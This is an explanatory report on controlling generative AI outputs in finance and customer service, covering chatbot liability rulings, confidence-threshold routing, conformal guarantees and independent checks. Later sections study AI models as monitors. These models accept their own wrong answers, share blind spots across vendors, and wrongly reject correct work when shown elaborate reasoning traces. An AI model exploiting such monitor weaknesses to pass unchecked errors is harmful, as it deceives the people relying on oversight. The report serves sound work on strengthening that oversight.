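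### Drafting and deciding

A boundary should also specify whether the model drafts or decides. For matters with significant impact, such as legal or regulatory ones, COSO suggests keeping AI assistance separate from the authoritative decision. The legal team with the scanned faxes began requiring reviewers to confirm extracted clauses before anyone based a legal decision on them. In another case, an AI assistant drafted customer emails that sometimes contained internal jargon and unpublished product plans. The company added filters and prevented staff from sending the drafts externally without human review.

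The invoice model's values trigger payments, so in practice they determine how much each supplier receives, even if the company calls them drafts. To make the amount a draft, the company would have to store it as a proposal and require a separate step to release the payment, such as a person's approval or an automatic comparison with the purchase order. If payment goes ahead unless somebody objects in time, the model's output still determines the payment whenever nobody checks it.

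### Chatbots that answer customers directly

A customer chatbot has no such step. Its answer reaches the customer at once, and the customer may spend money because of it. The best-known legal case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for C$1,630.36 in total and applied in time, but didn't get the refund.

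Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to double-check one part of the site against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The case shows that a company may be liable for a chatbot's wrong answer even if the chatbot links to the right one. It doesn't show that generative AI made the error, because Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked.

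A German case from 2026 is closer to the problem of confident error. Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments, had an AI chatbot on its website. When asked whether the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot answered yes and offered to book an appointment. Neither had qualified as a specialist. The company said the chatbot drew only on the company's website texts and FAQs, which contained no false claims about the two doctors. It also argued that the system worked autonomously and that customers know chatbots make mistakes.

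On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these arguments. As Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. It added that the company should have expected patients to ask about qualifications and could reasonably have prevented the false answers before launch. The court ordered the company to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repeat. It also allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

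The company's fix shows the limits of a content filter. After a consumer association complained, the company told the chatbot to answer questions about specialists neutrally and added a filter that removes the German word for a specialist doctor. This blocks the error already found, but the chatbot might still make the same claim in other words or invent a different qualification. The filter would presumably also block true statements about other doctors at the practice who were specialists.

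DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may be part of a trend towards strict liability, which applies however careful a company has been. The Canadian decision doesn't go that far, because it rested on a lack of reasonable care, and Air Canada offered little evidence that it had taken any. In a related case from May 2026, the Munich court LG München I (2026) held that AI-generated summaries in search results are the search company's own content. DLA Piper found no comparable US decision on a company's chatbot, but a 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) found no reported South African case either, though they think courts there could plausibly adopt the Canadian reasoning.

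These cases also raise the question of whose losses to count in the cost-of-checking formula. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong refund advice 3% of the time, a check would catch 70% of the errors, and each misled customer loses $650. A check is then worth about $13.65 per answer. But if only one misled customer in 50 claims the money back, the company loses an average of $13 per error, and the check is worth only about 27 cents per answer to the company. A company that counts only its own losses would skip any check that costs more than that, and most misled customers would not get their money back.

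Checking every reply before the customer sees it would make the chatbot too slow to be useful, so the company has to rely mainly on limiting which questions the chatbot may answer in its own words. The company can list the questions on which customers are likely to act, such as those about refunds, prices and professional qualifications. For these, the chatbot can display an approved passage word for word or transfer the customer to an employee. It can generate its own answers to lower-risk questions. An approved passage can also be wrong or out of date, but every customer gets the same text, so one correction fixes it for all later customers.

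## Using a confidence score to decide what goes unchecked

Within the boundary, the company still has to decide which outputs a person checks. The usual method is threshold routing. Software gives each output a confidence score and sends those below a cut-off to a person. The rest take effect without anyone looking at them.

COSO describes, as an example, a generative AI agent that reconciles accounts by matching entries in one set of records with entries in another. The agent posts a match by itself only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match triggers no policy exception. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a person to decide. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff then sample the new postings for accuracy. COSO also wants staff to redo some reconciliations by hand from time to time. It warns of "threshold creep", in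 which the threshold loosens until the company automates too much.

The threshold responds only to low scores, so a wrong match with a score of 99% goes into the accounts. COSO's "hallucination guardrails" have the same weakness because they require extra review or a source citation, or block an action, only when confidence falls below an acceptable level. In the reconciliation example, only the policy rules, the sampling and the manual reconciliations could reveal a confident error.

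Suppose the invoice team picks a cut-off that sends 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly invoices to a clerk:

| | Invoices | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a clerk | 2,000 | 180 | 9% |
| Auto-accepted | 8,000 | 120 | 1.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

The score is useful, because the clerk's queue is a fifth of the invoices but contains 180 of the 300 errors. If the score were uninformative, the queue would contain only about 60. The other 120 errors are above the cut-off, so reviewers never see them. If reviewers catch only 70% of the errors in the queue, they miss another 54, and the company makes 174 wrong payments a month. Hiring better reviewers can prevent at most those 54.

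### Sampling the accepted outputs

The company can estimate how many errors pass the cut-off by checking a random sample of auto-accepted invoices. In a sample of 400, it should expect about 6 errors. The 9% error rate in the queue can't be used to estimate the rate among accepted invoices.

Six errors give only a rough estimate of the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 3.2%, or roughly 45 to 260 wrong payments a month. After three such months, with 18 errors in 1,200 invoices, the range narrows to about 0.9% to 2.4%, provided the model, the prompt and the mix of suppliers have stayed the same. Even if a month's sample contained no errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.75%, or 60 wrong payments a month.

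The result also depends on how staff check the sample. A clerk who compares the model's answer with the page and misses 30% of errors would find about four of the six, so the company would underestimate its error rate. It is safer to have a clerk enter the values from the original invoice without seeing the model's answer. At $5 an invoice, that costs $2,000 a month.

Sampling measures errors but removes very few of them. Correcting the 6 errors leaves about 114 in the payment run. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, that mandatory sample checks in finance also cover automatically approved items. A bank can also use those verified answers to update its scoring method.

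### The trade-off between coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of outputs that the company accepts automatically. Risk here is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The invoice cut-off has a coverage of 80% and a risk of 1.5%. Raising the cut-off usually lowers both, so the company has fewer unseen errors but more outputs to review.

*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measures this trade-off in a system that government staff in Bangladesh use to digitise land registers. The model reads handwritten index pages, and the software scores each field by the lowest probability the model gave to any token in it. A page's score is that of its lowest-scoring field. The researchers tested several cut-offs on about 5,100 pages from 15 villages that the model had not seen in training.

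| Cut-off | Pages at or above it | Of those, fully correct | Share of all wrong pages below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 73.0% | 98.6% | 92.0% |
| 0.98 | 62.7% | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| 0.99 | 52.8% | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| 0.995 | 40.5% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.999 | 12.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Raising the cut-off from 0.99 to 0.999 increases accuracy by 0.6 percentage points but cuts coverage from about half the pages to an eighth. The office uses 0.99, at which 19 of 2,702 pages above the cut-off were wrong. A person still checks each of these pages by comparing the values with the scan and confirming them with one key. Pages below the cut-off get a field-by-field review, and a second person approves every record.

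These are good results for a confidence score, and they owe much to how the software combined the token probabilities. The lowest token probability separated correct pages from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.946. The AUROC was only 0.525 for the first token's probability, because a misread digit is often not the first one. An invoice score should likewise reflect the less certain of its two fields, since a correct amount doesn't help if the payment terms are wrong.

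Even with a strong confidence score, some of the highest-scoring values will be wrong. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) combined several signals to score fields that a model had taken from invoices. The model got about 26% of the fields wrong overall, while 99.1% of the values in the highest confidence band were right. Accepting that band unchecked would still let through about 9 wrong values in every 1,000.

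There is also a minimum amount of review that no score can avoid. If a model's error rate is *μ* and the company wants a rate of at most *α* among accepted outputs, Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that it must send at least this share to review:

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*).

The formula assumes a perfect score, which sends only wrong outputs to review. With such a score, the invoice company would have to review at least 0.015/0.985 of its invoices, or about 153 a month, to cut its error rate from 3% to 1.5%. It now reviews 2,000 a month to reach that rate, so a better score could eliminate up to about 1,850 of those reviews.

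The cut-off should depend partly on the cost of checking. Suppose again that a check costs $2 and catches 70% of errors, and that each missed error costs $200. Checking an invoice in the queue then prevents an average loss of $12.60, while checking an accepted invoice prevents $2.10. Compared with no review, reviewing only the queue saves the company $21,200 a month after the cost of checking, and reviewing everything saves $22,000. Threshold routing therefore captures nearly all of the benefit with a fifth of the checks. This is the best argument for using it, but it assumes that every missed error costs about the same.

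### Setting a threshold on one set of cases and testing it on another

To choose a cut-off, a company needs invoices with verified answers. If it tries many cut-offs on the same invoices and keeps the one that looks best, the result will be too optimistic, because part of the apparent success is luck. The company can avoid this by splitting the verified invoices into two sets before anyone sees the results. It chooses the cut-off on the first set, then measures coverage and risk on the second without changing it.

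Munim and colleagues show that the estimate can be too high. On the villages they set aside for choosing a cut-off, the lowest one that reached 99% accuracy was 0.965. On the test villages, it gave 98.7% accuracy, or 13 errors per 1,000 accepted pages instead of 10.

They also kept all the pages from each village in one set, which made the test harder and more realistic. Pages from one village share handwriting and register style, so dividing them at random would have put near-copies in both sets. The invoice team should likewise keep each supplier's invoices in one set if it wants to know how the cut-off will work on a new supplier.

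With more verified cases, a team can use a less cautious cut-off. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers models that grade other models' answers and pass on the uncertain ones. In an exploratory simulation, a rule with a built-in safety margin passed on a median of 32% of judgments with 96 verified cases and 13% with 384, and the risk also fell.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, says that a team must not relax the cut-off once it has seen the test errors, and that if no cut-off meets every requirement, the system doesn't qualify for automatic processing. A team that does change the cut-off after a bad result on the second set needs a fresh set of cases to test it, because the second set has now influenced the choice.

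### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods turn a score into a decision rule with a stated statistical guarantee, without requiring the score to be calibrated or the errors to follow any particular distribution. The basic form, described in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability the user chooses. *Learn then Test* (2021), by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues, includes a version for accepting or withholding a single answer, which is what threshold routing needs.

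The version that Kotte uses works as follows:

1. The company chooses a maximum error rate for accepted outputs, say 1%, and a tolerable chance of missing that target, say 5%.
2. It takes cases with verified answers, starts with the strictest cut-off, and counts the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. It calculates an upper limit on the true error rate that allows for bad luck in the sample. If the limit is at or below 1%, the cut-off passes.
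4. It moves to the next lower cut-off and repeats the test, stops at the first failure, and uses the last cut-off that passed.

The guarantee is that there is at most a 5% chance of choosing a cut-off whose true error rate exceeds 1%. With an exact binomial calculation, a cut-off passes if 299 accepted invoices contain no errors, or if 473 contain one. At 80% coverage, the company would need about 374 verified invoices to have 299 accepted ones. The invoice team's cut-off would usually fail this test because its true error rate is 1.5%, which is above the 1% limit.

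Testing many cut-offs makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. Because the procedure tests them in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, the 5% limit covers the whole search. This holds even if the error rate among accepted outputs doesn't always fall as the cut-off rises. For example, a very high cut-off may accept only a few outputs, so one confident error among them raises the rate sharply. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives a guarantee for a simpler rule, which picks the lowest cut-off that meets the target. That guarantee depends on how much the choice changes when one case is added or removed.

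The guarantee holds only if the verified cases and the future ones are effectively random draws from the same source. A new supplier, scanner or model version can break that assumption. Kotte tested this by setting cut-offs on one dataset and applying them to another on which the model's ordinary error rate was above the target. The error rate among accepted outputs exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. On familiar data, rule-of-thumb thresholds missed their targets in only 7.5% to 12.5% of settings, but they came with no guarantee for any one deployment.

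The guarantee also applies only to the average, not to each group. Munim and colleagues used a method of this kind to set a cut-off of 0.989, and 99.2% of the accepted test pages were correct, but the figure was below 99% in 5 of the 15 villages. The calculation had assumed that pages were independent, but pages written in the same hand are not. A company could likewise meet a 1% error target overall while getting one small supplier's invoices wrong far more often. Munim and colleagues recommend starting each new village with a stricter cut-off and auditing the pages that pass.

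A guarantee on the error rate doesn't make a confidence score any better at separating right values from wrong ones. Jin and colleagues applied a conformal gate to values that two models had extracted from real invoices, with a target of at most 10% errors. When the gate used the models' stated confidence, it could accept only 1.6% of one model's values and 0.1% of the other's. Some wrong values had a stated confidence of 90% or more, so almost no cut-off met the target. The models' values matched the answer key only 52% and 54% of the time, so by Kotte's formula even a perfect score could have let the gate accept no more than about 60%. With a combined score that drew mostly on other evidence, such as where the value sat on the page, the gate accepted 39% and 43%.

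### How much review a score saves

In *The Checking Problem*, independent researcher Ahuja (2026) measured how much of a tool's output a person still has to check. Ahuja tested four models on six document tasks from regulated finance, using three set-ups for each, for a total of 72 configurations. The plain set-up only asked the model to do the task. The second also required the model to cite its source, state its confidence and decline when the document didn't support an answer. The third added a pass in which the model compared its output with the source and corrected it. Ahuja ran each configuration three times and scored 5,093 pieces of output.

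Of the 72 configurations, 57 met the demonstration standard, which required getting one case entirely right once. The production standard required 99% accuracy across all cases and repeats, identical answers to identical inputs, citations that occur in the source at least 95% of the time, and an AUROC of at least 0.70 for stated confidence. 32 configurations met it. Of the 25 that met only the demonstration standard, 22 fell short on accuracy and 15 on confidence. None failed on confidence alone, but three failed solely because their answers changed between runs.

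Accuracy varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting 12 fixed fields from a fund document | Synthetic | 100% |
| Screening names against a reference list | Synthetic | 98.3% |
| Reconciling a balance with a list of transactions | Synthetic | 79.9% |
| Classifying clients under EU investment rules | Synthetic | 88.9% |
| Summarising a filing with citations | Real | 96.4% |
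| Comparing terms across four filings | Real | 88.1% |

The figures for real filings are weaker evidence of correctness than they look. The score for summaries measured only whether the quoted passages occur in the filing, so a summary could misrepresent those passages and still score well. Stated confidence was barely better than chance on this task, with an AUROC of 0.52.

Ahuja then calculated the review burden, the share of output that a person must check to keep the remaining errors at or below 1%. Ahuja set the threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

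| Set-up | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | Review burden | Configurations that stayed within 1% | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | None stated | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 0.63 | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Citations, confidence and self-check | 94.8% | 0.65 | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The plain set-up stayed within the limit every time because people had to check everything. Asking for citations and confidence halved the work but let too many errors through in 3 of 20 configurations. The self-check did so in 4, only one more, and neither design is dependable, although Ahuja describes the self-check as the only set-up that breaks the limit. There is stronger evidence that the self-check took almost twice as long as the second set-up, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

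Ahuja also reports that choosing the threshold with hindsight understates the review burden by a factor of about 2.7. That ratio comes from the plain set-up, where the burden was 37.5% with hindsight and 100% without it. With citations and confidence, the figures were 40% and 49%, so the bias was much smaller for a tool that has a score.

The study has a single author and few cases, and its acceptance standards reflect one practitioner's judgment. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. During the study, Ahuja found an error in one answer key that had cost two models marks for correct answers. None of the automatic checks had detected it. An invoice team that builds its own test set also risks marking correct answers as wrong.

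Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much checking an AI system needs. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Scale AI, tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. READY is their method for deciding how much human review a system needs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the audits right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76% accuracy after review, GPT-5.4 needed a person to check 39.2% of the cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.681 against 0.601 for GPT-5.4. Across the 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated.

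READY calculates the reliability of the whole process as

*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*,

where *c* is coverage, *a* is the accuracy of accepted outputs and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. In the invoice example, *c* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.985. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the queue, *h* is 0.973, and the formula gives 98.3%, or about 174 errors in 10,000.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that *h* was 90% rather than measuring it. The review percentages depend on that assumption, which also makes any target above 90% unreachable. Their published results imply that about 16% of the Sonnet 5 audits accepted for being above the cut-off were wrong. A process can meet its overall target even when its unchecked outputs are much less accurate than most users would expect.

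The study also supports leaving a margin when choosing a cut-off. The researchers chose each cut-off on 375 cases and tested it on the other 375. When they aimed exactly at the target, 46% of the resulting policies qualified on the second set, compared with 95% when they aimed five percentage points higher.

Scores with few distinct values are also hard to use because they offer few possible cut-offs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five values, and no cut-off short of full review met the requirement. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better than the equally accurate MiniMax-M3, but 61.9% of its answers needed review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable cut-off was far stricter than necessary. A company should therefore compare systems at several targets.

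### When a company may rely on a score

A company should validate the score separately for each use case, with its own documents and the exact set-up it plans to use. Validating the score on invoices doesn't validate it for contract summaries, even with the same model. If no cut-off meets the target with a reasonable amount of review, the company should treat the score as uninformative. It can then check everything, find other evidence or leave the task outside the boundary.

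Once the cut-off is in use, the company has to keep randomly sampling outputs above it, because nothing else in threshold routing reveals the errors that pass. It also has to decide whether it can accept the error rate the sample shows. For the invoice team, 120 wrong payments a month at $200 each come to $24,000. That may be tolerable for overpayments it can partly recover, but a similar error rate would be intolerable for changes to suppliers' bank details.

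The score should never be the only control. The $20,000 payment cap applies to every invoice, whatever its score, and so should any other check the company can afford to run on all of them. To catch the 120 errors above the cut-off, these checks have to use information other than the model's confidence, such as the purchase order or the arithmetic on the invoice.

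## Checks that do not depend on the model's own judgment

The invoice team needs an independent check to find the 120 wrong invoices that pass the confidence cut-off each month. An independent check tests an output without relying on the judgment of the model that produced it. Some checks are more independent than others. Software that compares an amount with a purchase order uses only the amount from the model, whereas a second model may make the same mistakes as the first because it may have learned from much of the same text.

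This table ranks six kinds of check, starting with those that share least with the model.

| Check | What it shares with the model | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation, or comparison with another record | Only the value being tested | $1,840 on an order for $1,480 | Errors in anything the other record leaves out |
| Format and range rules | Only the value being tested | A due date in 2062, or a payment of $1,480,000 | A plausible wrong number |
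| Looking up a cited source | The model's choice of source | An invented law or contract | A real source that says something else |
| Searching for a quoted passage | The model's choice of source and passage | An invented or altered quotation | A genuine quotation that doesn't support the claim |
| A second model | Probably much of the training data, and often the same input text | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Mistakes both models make |
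| The same model asked again | Everything except the element of chance | Slips that vary between attempts | Errors the model repeats |

An independent check can still be weak, as the format rules show.

### Arithmetic and other records

Purchasing staff usually record an agreed price before the invoice arrives, so the purchase order is a good source of evidence. Suppose software compares the 8,000 auto-accepted invoices with their orders and catches 80% of the 120 errors, leaving 24. The comparison also flags some correct readings, for example when a supplier has shipped only part of an order. If 5% of the 7,880 correct invoices fail to match, staff have to review 490 mismatches in total. Reviewing them at $2 each costs $980 and prevents $19,200 in losses, provided staff resolve every mismatch correctly.

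The other 24 errors probably aren't a random selection. Some are on invoices for things the company buys without an order, such as electricity. Others concern payment terms that the order doesn't state. The company may also allow small differences between order and invoice, which can include a missed 2% discount.

Recalculation works even without an order. Software can add up the line items and tax and compare the result with the total. But if the same model reads both the line items and the total, the check is not fully independent, because a model that misreads the total may also produce line items that fit it. Taking the line items from separate text-recognition software reduces this risk.

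Omissions are harder to catch, since most checks test something the model wrote. The company needs a list of what the output should contain, and that list must come from outside the model. In one of COSO's examples, an operations team used generative AI to combine cost data from several freight carriers. One carrier changed its data format, and fuel surcharges disappeared from the cost reports. The remaining figures would still have passed a format check. The team added a nightly check that compared the fields it received with the fields it expected. The invoice team could similarly use supplier contracts to list which invoices should carry a discount.

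### Citations and quotations

Looking up a source shows whether it exists. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without web access. On a subset of 350 questions, only about half of the laws and rulings the models cited were correct. The rest did not exist or were the wrong authority. Checking an official register would catch the invented ones, but not real laws and rulings that don't govern the question.

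Giving a model access to documents reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. Manrique and colleagues cite earlier research which found that commercial legal tools that retrieve documents before answering were still wrong 17% to 33% of the time.

Searching the document for the exact words of a quotation is a stricter check, but it can't show that the quotation supports the claim. Suppose a model reports that the buyer may cancel at any time and quotes "the buyer may cancel the order without charge". The search finds those words, but the sentence in the contract begins "If delivery is more than 30 days late". Software can display the surrounding paragraph, but a person or another model has to judge whether it supports the claim.

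### When miss rates multiply

A second check may catch some of the errors that the first one misses. If one check misses a share *m*₁ of errors, another misses *m*₂, and their misses are independent, the share that both miss is *m*₁ × *m*₂. The purchase-order match misses 20% of errors. If a second model missed 60%, independently of the match, the two together would miss 12%, or about 14 of the 120 errors.

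If the two checks' misses aren't independent, the number of errors that get past both could be anywhere from 0 to 24. It is 0 if the second model catches every error that the purchase-order match misses, and 24 if it catches none of them. The company can't work out the actual number from the two miss rates, so it has to run both checks on the same known errors and count how many get past both.

Repeating one kind of check makes the problem worse. A second model that catches 40% of the errors leaves 72 when used alone. The table shows the effect of adding more models like it, under two assumptions. In the middle column, every error is equally easy to catch and the models miss errors independently. In the right-hand column, all the models miss the same half of the errors, and each catches 80% of the rest.

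| Number of checking models | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 |
| 2 | 43 | 62 |
| 3 | 26 | 60 |
| 5 | 9 | 60 |

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) derives a general rule for the share of errors that survive repeated checks. If *α* is the chance that a check passes a particular error, the share that survives *k* checks is the average of *α*ᵏ over all errors. When every error is equally hard to catch, this equals the average *α* raised to the power *k*. When some errors are harder to catch than others, the share is larger for two or more checks, because the errors that survive the early checks are the ones most likely to pass the later checks too. Testing a single checking model gives the same result in both cases.

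In Han's main example, half of the answers start out wrong, each check catches 70% of errors on average, and the correlation between two checks' verdicts on wrong answers is 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected if the checks were independent. After ten checks, the error rate among accepted answers is about 3,000 times what it would be with independent checks. Checks that also reject correct answers can do harm. A long series of them may remove correct answers faster than wrong ones if few correct answers are almost certain to pass each check.

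A check that uses different evidence is usually more useful than another check of the same kind. This advice follows from Han's mathematics, although Han tested the theory only on simulated data. Han also shows that two verdicts on each error are enough to estimate the correlation. The errors must be the model's own, because a checker that easily finds planted errors may still miss those the model tends to make.

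### Asking the same model again

Asking a model to confirm its own answer is easy but gives little independent evidence that the answer is right. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of the other models, even though the researchers hid which model had written each answer.

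When a model reworked a question without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it still made the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases. The self-check that Ahuja tested on finance documents took much longer and did not detectably improve accuracy.

A narrower question worked somewhat better. The researchers had the model identify the smallest visible difference between its answer and a rival answer, then check the image for that difference without seeing either answer. On an invoice, this would mean asking whether the second digit is a 4 or an 8. The method caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the correctly accepted ones. At those rates, the invoice team would catch about 29 of its 120 errors and reject about 950 correct invoices. Results may well be better on invoices, since medical images are hard for small models.

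### How often different models make the same error

Models from different companies make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time among 71 models on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time among 349 models on another (13% expected by chance). More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

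The overlap was greater still in the Colombian test. On 305 multiple-choice questions, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting couldn't identify which one. A few of the questions were flawed or relied on documents the models hadn't seen, which probably added to the shared errors.

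Different models also tend to make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much information a panel of models really provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number of effectively independent votes is

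*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*).

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The three most closely correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, so using several vendors doesn't guarantee independence.

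Some of these errors are debatable, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous. But the panel still provided only 2.7 effective votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate task with fixed answers.

Agreement between two models may be better evidence on invoices than in these tests. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, but an amount can be wrong in thousands of ways, so two models are unlikely to reach the same wrong amount by coincidence. They could still both misread the same smudge or choose the same wrong total. The second model should read the invoice without seeing the first model's answer, so that it is less likely to agree with a plausible mistake.

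### Whether generative AI can govern generative AI

COSO lists multi-model validation as one of five approaches to putting its principles into practice. A company using it compares outputs across "independent AI models or deterministic benchmark algorithms", where the algorithms are fixed calculations. The case for comparing AI models depends on how independent they are.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence in COSO's favour. The study tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and measured how much more often a model's answers were right once a checking model had filtered them. Checkers from a different model family helped more than checkers from the same family, and self-checking helped least. The benefit shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

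Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, found 56 errors in a fresh session, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. If the two models' misses had been independent, together they would have found about 96.

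The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The best pair still missed more than 40% of the planted errors. The exact figures are uncertain because Song matched findings to planted errors automatically and couldn't check the Claude records against raw output.

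On balance, a second model is worth using where the company has no record to compare against, such as for contract summaries. Disagreement between models is a more useful signal than agreement. In Kohli's test, the panel's majority answer was wrong 36.9% of the time when any judge disagreed, about four times the rate when the judges were unanimous. A company can therefore send disagreements to a person, but it shouldn't treat agreement as proof that an answer is correct.

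The company also has to choose the second model based on the errors it makes. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns of a "consensus of correlated errors" and proposes giving more weight to checkers whose failures are statistically independent of those of the model they check. It treats identical failures on easy tasks as particularly strong evidence that two models are not independent.

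### Model overseers that reject correct work

Many AI systems return an answer with a procedural trace, a written account of the steps the model supposedly took. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a second model judging such work can also be too suspicious, although one might expect a thorough-looking trace to persuade it to accept bad work.

Researchers asked five models, acting as overseers, to check 19 restaurant recommendations against requirements such as price and service. Each recommendation had a correct version and a version that broke exactly one requirement. The evidence always included a customer review that revealed the violation. The researchers either omitted the trace or presented it as a four-step summary, a detailed walkthrough, or a walkthrough with an added claim that the requirement in question had been re-examined. They also varied whether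 each review had a label naming the restaurant.

Across 4,551 judgments, the overseers caught nearly all the errors whatever the trace. But without labels, the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with the most elaborate one. The increase was largest in three open-weight models:

| Overseer | No trace, no labels | Most elaborate trace, no labels | No trace, labels | Most elaborate trace, labels |
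|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The rates for two Claude Opus models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% without labels, and didn't rise significantly with or without labels. Labels reduced false alarms for every overseer. Without them, about 60% of the false alarms came with the explanation that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Even with labels, the three open-weight models rejected more correct work as the trace became more detailed, often because no review confirmed a requirement.

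Qwen3-Next's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. So a model used as a checker can also be confidently wrong.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Chen and colleagues calculate that if half the work is flawed, the detailed trace is worthwhile only when a missed error does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If 1.5% is flawed, as among the auto-accepted invoices, the same calculation gives a ratio of nearly 1,000. An overseer that rejected 39% of the 7,880 correct invoices would send more than 3,000 of them to clerks each month.

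The study covers one kind of task, and the evidence of each error was always in view, so it doesn't show whether a trace could help to hide an error that is harder to find. For the invoice team, a sensible precaution is to give the checking model the invoice and the labelled extracted values, but not the first model's account of how carefully it worked. The team should also test the checker on invoices it knows to be correct, since a test containing only errors can't reveal false alarms.

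### A layered design that ignores the model's stated confidence

HALO combines several of these checks and gives no weight to the model's opinion of its own accuracy. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. All four authors work for FlowX.AI, a company that sells AI software. The design has six layers:

1. The model answers from approved documents.
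2. Fixed workflows limit which steps it can take.
3. Source matching, arithmetic and a second model test each output.
4. The system declines to answer or calls a person if the evidence is too weak.
5. A log records every step.
6. Continuous monitoring looks for falling quality.

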